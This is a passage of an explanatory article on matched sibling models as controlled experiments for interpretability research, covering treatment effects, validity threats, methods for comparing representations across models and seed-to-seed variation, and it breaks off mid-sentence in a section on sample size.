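# Matched sibling models as natural experiments on what shapes a network's internals

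## What is a matched pair of models, and what can it show?

Two neural networks form a matched pair when a developer trains both with the same recipe except for one known choice. The recipe is everything the developer controls: the architecture, tokenizer, data and their order, optimizer, and random seed. If the models in a pair differ only in their activation function, any other difference between them beyond ordinary training noise comes from the activation function.

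Researchers mostly use such comparisons to explain test scores, but the comparisons can also help explain a network's internals, meaning its activations, neurons, attention patterns and learned directions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most researchers who study internals describe the computations a finished model performs and rarely ask why those computations developed. Answering that question requires comparing models that developed differently, and a matched pair is the smallest set that allows this.

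### The parts of a language model

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Training one starts with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after every batch the optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The seed fixes the random parts of this process, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

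Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out normalisation:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The running total h is the residual stream. Every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between token positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on and adds in a weighted mix of what they hold. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The MLP, or feed-forward block, treats each position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, which expands the vector to a much wider one, applies the activation function σ to every entry, and projects the result back down. Each entry of the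 wide middle vector is a neuron. Activations are the numbers all these parts produce on a given input, whereas the model's weights, such as W₁ and W₂, stay the same from input to input.

Because σ acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Nothing singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream in that way, so researchers look for directions there instead. The two models in a pair can therefore hold much the same information in residual streams whose coordinates do not correspond at all.

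### One pair in detail

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They could not answer this by comparing existing models, because an English model and a multilingual one usually also differ in corpus, compute, architecture and seed. So they trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training procedure. Some were trained only on English, and the others on English plus one of eight languages, including French, Persian and Chinese.

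To compare two siblings, Mukherjee and colleagues rotated one model's activations onto the other's using 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 different concepts fall along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. "Wedding dress", for example, might be nearer to white in one model than in the other. They defined the models' disagreement as the average gap between their positions. Two English-only models that differ only in seed also disagree somewhat, so they subtracted that amount. The remaining disagreement was above zero in all 32 comparisons, though with wide uncertainty for some languages. It was larger in the layers than in the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and on average it peaked in the middle layers.

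### The treatment effect

The logic behind this kind of study is that of a clinical trial, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write it down for model training. Call the recipe ψ, the change to it a (the treatment), and the measured result y (the outcome). The treatment effect is then

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, where ∅ stands for "no change". E is an average over the random variation that would show up if someone trained the same recipe again and again. The ψ is easy to overlook. Swapping the activation function in a small model trained on web text is one effect, swapping it in a large model trained on code is another, and nothing in the definition makes the two equal.

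König and colleagues mostly discuss losses and benchmark scores, but their definition allows any property of the model to be the outcome. Examples include the share of neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, the attention that heads place on the first token, and the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations). A researcher can compute each of these for each model separately and subtract one value from the other. Other internal measures, like the disagreement score of Mukherjee and colleagues, are defined only for two models together, so there are no separate values to subtract. For these, the researcher uses the seed baseline and tests whether a treated and an untreated model differ by more than two untreated models do.

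In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, argues that research on language systems largely avoids this problem. A researcher can build two versions of a system that differ at only one point, and running one doesn't affect the other. Comparing them gives the individual treatment effect, which is the effect for that one system. But researchers usually want to know a method's average effect across a population of systems, and for that purpose a single pair is a sample of one. Wankmüller proposes drawing a random sample of systems and running each with both methods. Few groups could afford to do this when every system is a language model trained from scratch.

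### Three designs, and where released suites belong

*Double Trouble* is a controlled experiment because both models were trained for the comparison. Even then, researchers must decide what counts as "the same recipe". *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures using 64 models trained from scratch at three sizes. It trains every configuration at its own two or three best learning rates, because a setting carried over from one architecture can handicap another. As a result, two of its siblings may differ in learning rate as well as architecture. The better kind of match depends on the question. Identical settings isolate the effect of the change itself, while equal tuning is closer to what a developer who adopted the new architecture would get.

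At the other end is an observational comparison, in which the researcher looks for a pattern across existing models that different people made for different purposes. König and colleagues describe the typical confounder, calendar time. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also increasingly fitted their training data to benchmark tasks, so a gain that looks architectural may come from the data. The comparison can also mislead when developers test many variants privately and release the best.

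*Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) first compares existing models and then creates a matched pair. It studies language models that run the same small stack of layers several times, with the number of passes called the depth. Cutting the number of passes makes predictions worse, partly because the output layer gives badly calibrated probabilities when the residual stream reaches it in an unfamiliar state. Across four models, this problem was associated with training at a single fixed depth, and it was absent in Huginn-0125, whose developers had varied the depth during training. This is weak evidence that fixed-depth training causes the problem, because the four models also differ in many other ways. Dau and colleagues therefore forked one checkpoint, continuing its training along two branches. After 1,000 steps with varied depth, miscalibration accounted for 5.1% of the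 apparent benefit of depth, down from 29.9%. In the branch trained for equally long at fixed depth, the share hardly changed. The fork showed that varying the depth caused the reduction for that checkpoint, and it took a small fraction of the compute needed to train two models from scratch.

A natural experiment lies between these designs. The difference arose for reasons unrelated to the study, but in a way that resembles a lottery. According to *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020), for that resemblance to be plausible, whatever decided who received the treatment must not result from the outcome and must be independent of every other cause of the outcome. Model training offers at least one good case, which König and colleagues take from work by Lesci and colleagues. The exact cutoff for a tokenizer's vocabulary is arbitrary, so subwords that just made it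 in closely resemble those that just missed, and comparing the two groups estimates the effect of giving a subword its own token. However, these subwords all share one model's weights, so the treatment of one can affect the outcome for another, a problem that separately trained siblings avoid.

Some organisations train a suite of sibling models by a common recipe and release it for others to study, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. Researchers who use a released suite did not assign the treatment, which is probably why the term "natural experiment" comes to mind. In *Natural Experiments*, Titiunik (2020) finds that writers use the term in three incompatible ways and proposes a strict definition with three conditions: the researcher neither designed nor carried out the assignment, the researcher does not know its probabilities, and some external event made it partly a matter of chance. A released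 suite meets the first condition but generally fails the other two, because its developers chose which model got which setting and usually recorded their choices.

A model suite more closely resembles the randomized third-party experiment in Titiunik's scheme. In Texas, state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to settle who would serve two years and who four, and Titiunik later used the draw to study how term length affects their work. Someone else also assigns the treatments in a model suite, but not at random. This matters less than it would with senators, because randomization guards against differences that existed before the treatment, and two networks have no earlier history apart from their recipe. Titiunik also notes that experiments without randomization are normal in the natural sciences when the experimenter can control the conditions well enough. A clean suite is therefore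 best described as a controlled experiment that somebody else ran. A suite whose members also differ in batch size, data or software version is more like an observational study, and calling it a natural experiment makes it sound more reliable than it is.

What the developer released determines whether an outsider can tell the clean suites from the others. *Puro-2B* (2026) separates open-weight families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, which come with weights and enough information to run them, from open-recipe releases, which also include the data (or a way to rebuild it), the training code, detailed configurations and intermediate artifacts. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that weights alone suffice for many questions about internals, but that questions about the role of training data often need the data, checkpoints or gradients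 too, and that repeated runs with different seeds support stronger conclusions. With open-weight siblings, outsiders must rely on the developer's statement that only one thing differs.

### Causes of a structure and effects of a structure

Matched pairs answer a different question from the standard interpretability tools, which intervene inside one finished network. Ablation removes a part, such as by setting a neuron to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the value from another run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats both as changes to the equations of a fixed network. Because the network is fixed, these interventions can show what a structure does in it, but not why training produced that structure or whether training could have succeeded without it.

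Research on class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of image, shows what training matched networks can test that deleting neurons cannot. Nearly all studies of these neurons' importance relied on deleting them one at a time (ablation). Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead trained image networks with an extra term in the objective that pushed selectivity down or up. Reducing selectivity a lot hardly affected test accuracy, but increasing it lowered accuracy. In a comparison at the strongest setting they cite, the networks with reduced selectivity came out 6% ahead in accuracy of those with increased selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, point out that this method could test whether selectivity is beneficial and whether networks need to learn it, and that ablation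 can test neither. They then followed the neurons over time and found that selective neurons emerge in the first epochs (passes through the training data), when deleting them does the most damage, and later remain as a leftover.

The two methods disagree because ablation measures how a network performs after suddenly losing neurons it developed with, whereas the sibling never came to depend on those neurons.

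In this case the treatment changed the internal structure directly and the outcome was accuracy, so the comparison also provides evidence about what selectivity causes. Most pairs don't support this kind of inference on their own. For example, a change of tokenizer alters both the internals and the behaviour, and showing that the change in internals caused the change in behaviour requires further evidence, usually from ablation or patching in both siblings.

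### Four ways a comparison can fail

König and colleagues take a list of four kinds of validity from the social sciences and apply it to research on foundation models in general. The list also applies to research on the models' internals with little change.

Statistical validity depends on whether there are enough models to make the estimate reliable. Studies of internals often have only one per condition. Biderman and colleagues collect several warnings about this. The attention heads that do most to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word sit in different layers from seed to seed. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can find different directions when they start from different random weights. If someone trains one model with each of two activation functions and finds such a head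 in layer 4 of one and layer 6 of the other, the difference is not yet evidence about activation functions, because a change of seed could also produce it. Even *Double Trouble*, which is careful about this, measures ordinary seed variation at each checkpoint from only three distinct pairs of runs.

If the estimate is reliable, the next question is internal validity, which is whether the difference comes from the treatment or from some hidden difference between the siblings. Mukherjee and colleagues had to deal with a compound treatment, because nobody can add French to a training run without either lengthening the run or taking English out. They tried both. In one version, the English-only sibling trained for 1,500 steps and the bilingual one for 3,000, so that both saw the same amount of English. In the other, both trained for 3,000 steps, and the English-only model saw twice as much English.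 They also ran each version with shared and with separate English documents. With English matched, the median disagreement beyond the seed baseline was 0.16 for shared documents and 0.18 for separate ones. With total training matched, it was 0.53 and 0.32. An effect remains in every version, so neither the extra training nor the missing English can be the whole explanation. But its size depends on what is matched, and on shared documents it is more than three times as large with total training matched as with English matched.

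External validity is whether an effect found with one recipe holds for the recipe of interest. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) frames the problem in terms of circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, which other models should have it, and what would make two circuits "the same"? The answer seems to depend on the level of description. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes in which the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved kept changing. A finding that a treatment removes a mechanism is therefore more likely to carry over than a finding about a particular neuron.

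Scale is the most common worry, since most groups can afford only small siblings. König and colleagues call these proxy models. They judge that controlled experiments on proxies are usually sound on the first two kinds of validity but weak on this one, and that only further runs at larger scale can settle whether the results hold there. A null result at small scale deserves as much caution as a positive one. *Physics of Language Models* reports that architectural differences can nearly disappear among carefully tuned 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and gives this as the reason for training larger models.

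The last kind, construct validity, is the degree to which the quantities in the experiment stand for the ideas in the research question. For example, a researcher might use the number of interpretable directions that a sparse autoencoder finds as a measure of what a model has learned. Biderman and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders find plausible-looking directions even in networks with random weights, so part of the count must reflect structure in the text or the labeller's own interpretation. If two siblings with different activation functions get different counts, the researcher can repeat the count on untrained copies of both, since a gap that exists before training cannot be something the models learned.

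The treatment may also differ from the one researchers want to study. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the data of interest instead. König and colleagues show that in privacy research, fine-tuning for several epochs exaggerates how much a model would memorise from a single pass in pretraining. Researchers can make the same mistake when studying internals. A fork that adds medical text at the end of training shows how late exposure changes existing representations. Those representations might have been quite different if the model had seen medical text from the first step.

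## How can the insides of two models be compared?

Neuron 5 in a layer of one model usually doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in the same layer of a sibling trained from another seed, even when the two models behave almost identically. Researchers therefore need a way to match the parts of the two models before they can measure what a treatment did to the internals.

### Permutation and rotation

Suppose someone reorders the neurons of a feed-forward block, W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, with a permutation matrix P and adjusts the weights on both sides:

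W₁′ = P W₁, b₁′ = P b₁, W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

σ acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons keep their new order until Pᵀ restores the old one, and the output is the same for every input. A layer with 2,048 neurons has 2,048! equivalent orderings, a number with nearly 6,000 digits, and all of them score the same on the training objective. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) used this freedom to align independently trained networks before merging them.

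The residual stream allows even more freedom, because its directions can rotate. A rotation of the stream cancels out if the weight matrices that connect each component to it include the opposite rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that RMSNorm, a common variant of the normalisation step before each component, doesn't interfere because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation leaves unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a trained model of 200 million parameters. Its loss, about 3.02, changed far less than it does between seeds. Neurons can't rotate like this, because σ would then act on mixtures of the original neurons.

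Real models use only part of the freedom the algebra permits. Some coordinates of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than any other, which would be very unlikely if training picked directions at random. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measured how much these symmetries matter. They trained two small GPT-2-style models independently, moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, and recorded how far the loss rose above the level expected from the endpoints. This excess was 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with the best reordering they could learn, and 0.41 when they also allowed the residual stream to rotate. Much of the apparent distance between the two models came from how each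 had arranged its parts.

### Neuron correlation and CKA

The simplest remedy is to match neurons by what they respond to. A researcher runs the same text through both models, records every neuron's activation at every token, and computes the correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. Each neuron's best match is the one in the other model with the highest correlation. Neurons that have a close match across seeds are called "universal neurons". This method handles permutation but fails under rotation, as a small example shows.

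Take two uncorrelated neurons, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The second model holds the same information, rotated by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

x₁ correlates with y₁ at 1/√2, or about 0.71, and x₂ correlates with y₂ at the same level. But x₂ also correlates with y₁ at 0.71, so the pairing is arbitrary. A researcher who counts only correlations above 0.9 would conclude that the second model lacks both neurons, although a later layer could recover them perfectly by reversing the rotation.

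Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching altogether. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put the activations of one model into a matrix X, with a row for each of n examples and a column for each neuron, and those of the other model into Y. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

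where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator covers every pairing of a neuron in X with a neuron in Y. It also equals the overlap between two tables of similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how close each example lies to every other example in each model. Rotation leaves those tables unchanged. In the example, XᵀX and YᵀY are both n times the identity matrix, so each has size √2·n and the denominator is 2n². The four entries of YᵀX are all n/√2 or −n/√2, and their squares also add up to 2n². CKA is therefore exactly 1.

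Both results are correct, since 0.71 describes individual neurons and 1 describes the whole layer. If the treatment is an activation function intended to give each neuron a single meaning, a rotation that mixes or separates meanings is the effect under study, and CKA will not detect it.

CKA does change when some directions stretch more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, partly because a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are examples. But this sensitivity also means that a few large directions can dominate CKA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test in which researchers removed components of a representation and CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Conversely, shifting a single example far enough can reduce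 the CKA of two otherwise identical representations to almost zero.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated activations get a positive similarity score, which grows with the ratio of width to number of examples. If the activations are random and vary equally in all d dimensions, the score for n examples is roughly d/(n + d), or about a third for 512 dimensions and 1,024 tokens. Reporting the highest score across all pairs of layers inflates the result further. The paper's correction repeatedly shuffles the examples in one model, so that they no longer match those in the other, and recomputes the score to find what chance alone produces. After this correction, much of the evidence that large networks converge on the same overall geometry disappeared, though agreement about which examples are each other's nearest neighbours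 remained. The inflation matters less for siblings of equal width and depth, because it is similar in every comparison, but uncorrected scores are hard to interpret if the treatment changes the width.

### Stitching and probes

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, whereas CKA only compares how the activations are arranged. Stitching joins the first layers of one model to the last layers of another through a small map and trains only the map. If a linear map is enough for the combined model to predict text well, the later layers can use what the earlier ones provide. The rise in loss from stitching is called the stitching penalty.

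Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, were early to apply this method to language models that differ in activation function. They compared small models with three and four layers (9.4 and 13 million parameters) that used either the standard GeLU or SoLU, which was designed to make neurons easier to interpret. At every layer, feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model hurt performance more than the reverse. They suggest that GeLU models may hold information that SoLU models lack.

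However, a penalty can also arise because the optimizer fits the map badly. To measure this, Brown and colleagues stitched each model to itself. The map then only has to pass activations through unchanged, so any penalty is optimization error. This error was larger for GeLU than for SoLU, but both mixed combinations had a larger penalty than GeLU stitched to itself, so poor fitting can't account for the whole penalty. The baselines did not stitch together GeLU models with different seeds. That might also produce a penalty, and without measuring it, it is unclear how much of the mixed penalty comes from the activation function.

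A low penalty can also mislead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses image networks that rely on different visual cues for the same task yet stitch together well. Stitching only requires that the later layers can use what they receive, so the two networks may still differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent. One alternative is to fit the map to reproduce the second model's own activations, without using the task loss. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds this a good compromise between comparing structure and comparing function.

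Probes test something narrower, such as whether a noun's being plural can be predicted from the activations. A separate probe can be trained on each sibling without matching their neurons, and rotation makes no difference because each probe learns its own direction. In the 45-degree example, two separately trained linear probes would do equally well, but a probe copied unchanged from the first model to the second would point 45 degrees off. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the models store the property in the same way, or that either of them uses it.

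Researchers can also transfer a probe from one model to another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps (with an added constant) between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. They used these maps to transfer probes and steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change behaviour. The transferred versions worked about as well as ones made for the target model. If a probe works in one matched sibling but fails when transferred to the other through a map that fits well, that would suggest the treatment reorganised how the model represents the probed property.

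### Sparse autoencoder dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could let researchers compare models by the concepts they represent. Researchers train an SAE on each sibling and match the two dictionaries of learned directions, looking for differences such as a direction for legal citations that appears in only one model. But the dictionaries also depend, sometimes heavily, on each SAE's own random seed, as Biderman and colleagues warn, so a mismatch may not reflect a difference between the models.

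Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the SAE's initial weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximise total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder direction (which detects the feature) and its decoder direction (which writes it back) both gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for Pythia-160M with dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,000. When they compared Pythia dictionaries from nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others.

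If two siblings' SAE dictionaries share 30% of their entries, the models might still be identical. The unshared entries don't seem to be junk, since many have clear, accurate descriptions. A good control is to train several SAEs on each sibling and check whether dictionaries differ more between the siblings than between SAEs trained on the same one.

The instability is milder in some settings. SAEs with an older design (ReLU with a sparsity penalty) agree more than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 entries on one layer of GPT-2. An average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser criterion that required only a similar decoder direction. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost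 none. Deleting entries from this unstable group did little harm to predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many as from the stable group. Together, however, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The runs apparently differed in which axes they used within that region, as in the 45-degree example. A difference between regions is therefore better evidence about the models than a difference between single entries.

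Some newer methods reduce the differences between SAE runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled dictionary entries from many runs and built more reproducible SAEs from the most stable entries. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes how SAEs are trained so that different seeds produce more similar dictionaries. It also reports that an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, appeared stable because every run began with the same weights. Using one SAE seed for both siblings could exaggerate their agreement in the same way.

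The rotation problem returns when matching across models trained from scratch, because their coordinates differ and cosine similarity between directions means little. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired entries that were active on the same tokens, then compared the geometry of the paired sets with measures that ignore rotation. It found considerable similarity between models such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The comparison left out pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and spaces or had no top keyword in common. Leaving them out raised the scores, so the result describes the entries that match well.

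Another approach is to train one dictionary for all the models at once. Crosscoders do this for model pairs. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four models of about a billion parameters from different families with different tokenizers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs, and its entries' activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Some of that agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards entries that let one model's activations reconstruct another's. Ognev and colleagues checked for this by selecting entries separately for each model, and agreement remained higher than with earlier methods. In matched pairs, the same objective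 could hide a real but modest difference between siblings.

### Pairs trained from scratch and forks

Most of these difficulties come from comparing models that started from different random weights. Forked models start from the same weights, so neuron 5 in one initially corresponds to neuron 5 in the other, and moderate further training seems to preserve most of that correspondence.

Brown and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They used 100 copies of BERT, an older language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of training batches and the starting weights of the final classifier. All did about equally well on the task, but on a harder test some used syntax while others relied on word overlap. Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst copies on that test and joined the early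 layers of one copy to the later layers of another, with no map in between. Joining them at an early layer reduced accuracy almost not at all. When the join was past about three quarters of the depth, accuracy dropped clearly if the two copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group.

With forks, researchers can therefore interpret the result of subtracting activations coordinate by coordinate, or of moving a neuron from one sibling to the other. Subtracting the activations of two models trained from scratch would mostly measure arbitrary differences in how their coordinates are arranged. The BERT copies were fine-tuned only briefly, however, and a fork trained for much longer could drift further, so it is worth repeating the stitch without a map before relying on shared coordinates.

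### Subliminal learning as evidence

Subliminal learning, a term from Cloud and colleagues (2025), also suggests that models with a common origin share something internally. In their experiments, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A "student" fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats too, although the data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Their proposed explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step towards the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's.

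Later work shows that subliminal learning does not require shared initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia-160M siblings that shared their initial weights, their data order, both or neither. They fine-tuned students on numbers a teacher had generated and counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

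| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer occurred in every condition but was far stronger when teacher and student were forks of one pretrained model. In Pythia, sharing only the initial weights also helped. In a second family, OLMo, forks again did best, but sharing initial weights did not help models trained on different data. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, even forks had no consistent advantage.

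This is weaker evidence for shared coordinates than the BERT experiment, because two models could link certain numbers to certain animals in similar ways without storing either in the same place. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, these still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia. Transfer also depends heavily on the individual models. Some checkpoints from the same training run were good teachers but poor students, so a low score may mean only that one of the two models transmits or acquires preferences poorly.

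## How much do models differ when only the random seed changes?

A researcher needs to know how large a gap the seed alone can produce before attributing a gap between siblings to the treatment. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that seemed to make steadily fewer errors as its training set grew, with a total drop of 14 test items. When its developers repeated the training with three new seeds, the average number of errors differed by only one item across the four training-set sizes, and the best size varied from seed to seed.

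The size of the seed effect depends on what researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. The variation between them exceeded the effect of every change to data or recipe in the study. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11 seeds per condition, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek every time, as they were trained to. Researchers comparing models' internals likewise need to establish how much each measure varies between seeds.

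### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on seeds. It adds nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters), for a total of ten seeds at each size including the originals, with 154 checkpoints per run.

Models trained with different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Cohen's κ between seeds, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

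To compare representations across seeds, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and sentiment. Probe scores followed similar paths for every seed, starting to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelling off around step 10,000. Models trained with different seeds therefore seem to encode similar amounts of linguistic information at similar times, though not necessarily in the same way.

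They also summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Nearly all runs passed through the states in the same order. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss and the only ones with outlying accuracy for their size. Both left the usual sequence of states well before their accuracy fell. A researcher who picked two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs at random would have a 38% chance of getting at least one of these outliers, and could easily mistake the damage from a loss spike for a treatment effect.

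Changing the seed in Pythia changes both the starting weights and the contents of the training sequences, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. *Physics of Language Models* found that changing only the starting weights, with the data order fixed, still caused substantial variation in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models.

The gap between seeds also changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they became sharply less alike as they began to use context. The larger models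 then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. All of them improved at predicting text throughout. Seeds disagreed most on rare words and on content words such as nouns. A baseline from one checkpoint, model size or kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

### Attention heads and universal neurons

Individual components can vary a lot even when overall performance is stable. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small GPT-style designs. They compared the heads' attention patterns on the same prompts and scored each head by its best match in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer design, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream looked much more stable, but they measured it with CKA, a similarity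 measure that a few large directions can dominate. The dip in the middle layers is firmer evidence than the contrast between heads and the residual stream, because it comes from a single measure.

Bali and colleagues also replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. In the deeper models, attention heads became more alike across seeds, while prediction quality hardly changed. A treatment can therefore affect the spread between seeds as well as the average, and researchers need several seeds in each condition to detect a change in spread.

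Coarser measures can miss variation between components. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to measure how similar each layer of a model is to its other layers. These similarity patterns had correlations above 0.99 between seeds.

Few individual neurons are that reproducible. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models with different seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each other model. Some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer. The excess correlation of neuron i is

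ϱᵢ = average over models m of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ),

where ρᵢⱼ is its correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is its correlation with the j-th random mixture.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) met this cutoff. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT2-small. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the share depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.3% of neurons in GPT2-small were universal with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

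Universal neurons are usually easy to describe. The most common type responds to one word or word fragment. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as the plural, or a topic such as Japan. In later layers, many raise or lower the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years, and a few mainly adjust how confident the prediction is.

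Nandan and colleagues report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. This is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the neurons. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. The result needs replication before anyone treats universality as a sign of importance.

The low percentages set a low upper limit on the overlap that a neuron-by-neuron comparison can find, so siblings with different activation functions that share only 2% of their neurons may match as well as two seeds of the same model. The percentages don't show that the models learned different things, because matching single neurons misses information held in rotated form.

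### How many pairs does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher trains n pairs, each with one treated and one untreated sibling, and measures the percentage of interpretable neurons in every model. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of that percentage across seeds, with and without the treatment, and let ρ be the correlation between the two members of a pair. The variance of the average difference D̄ is

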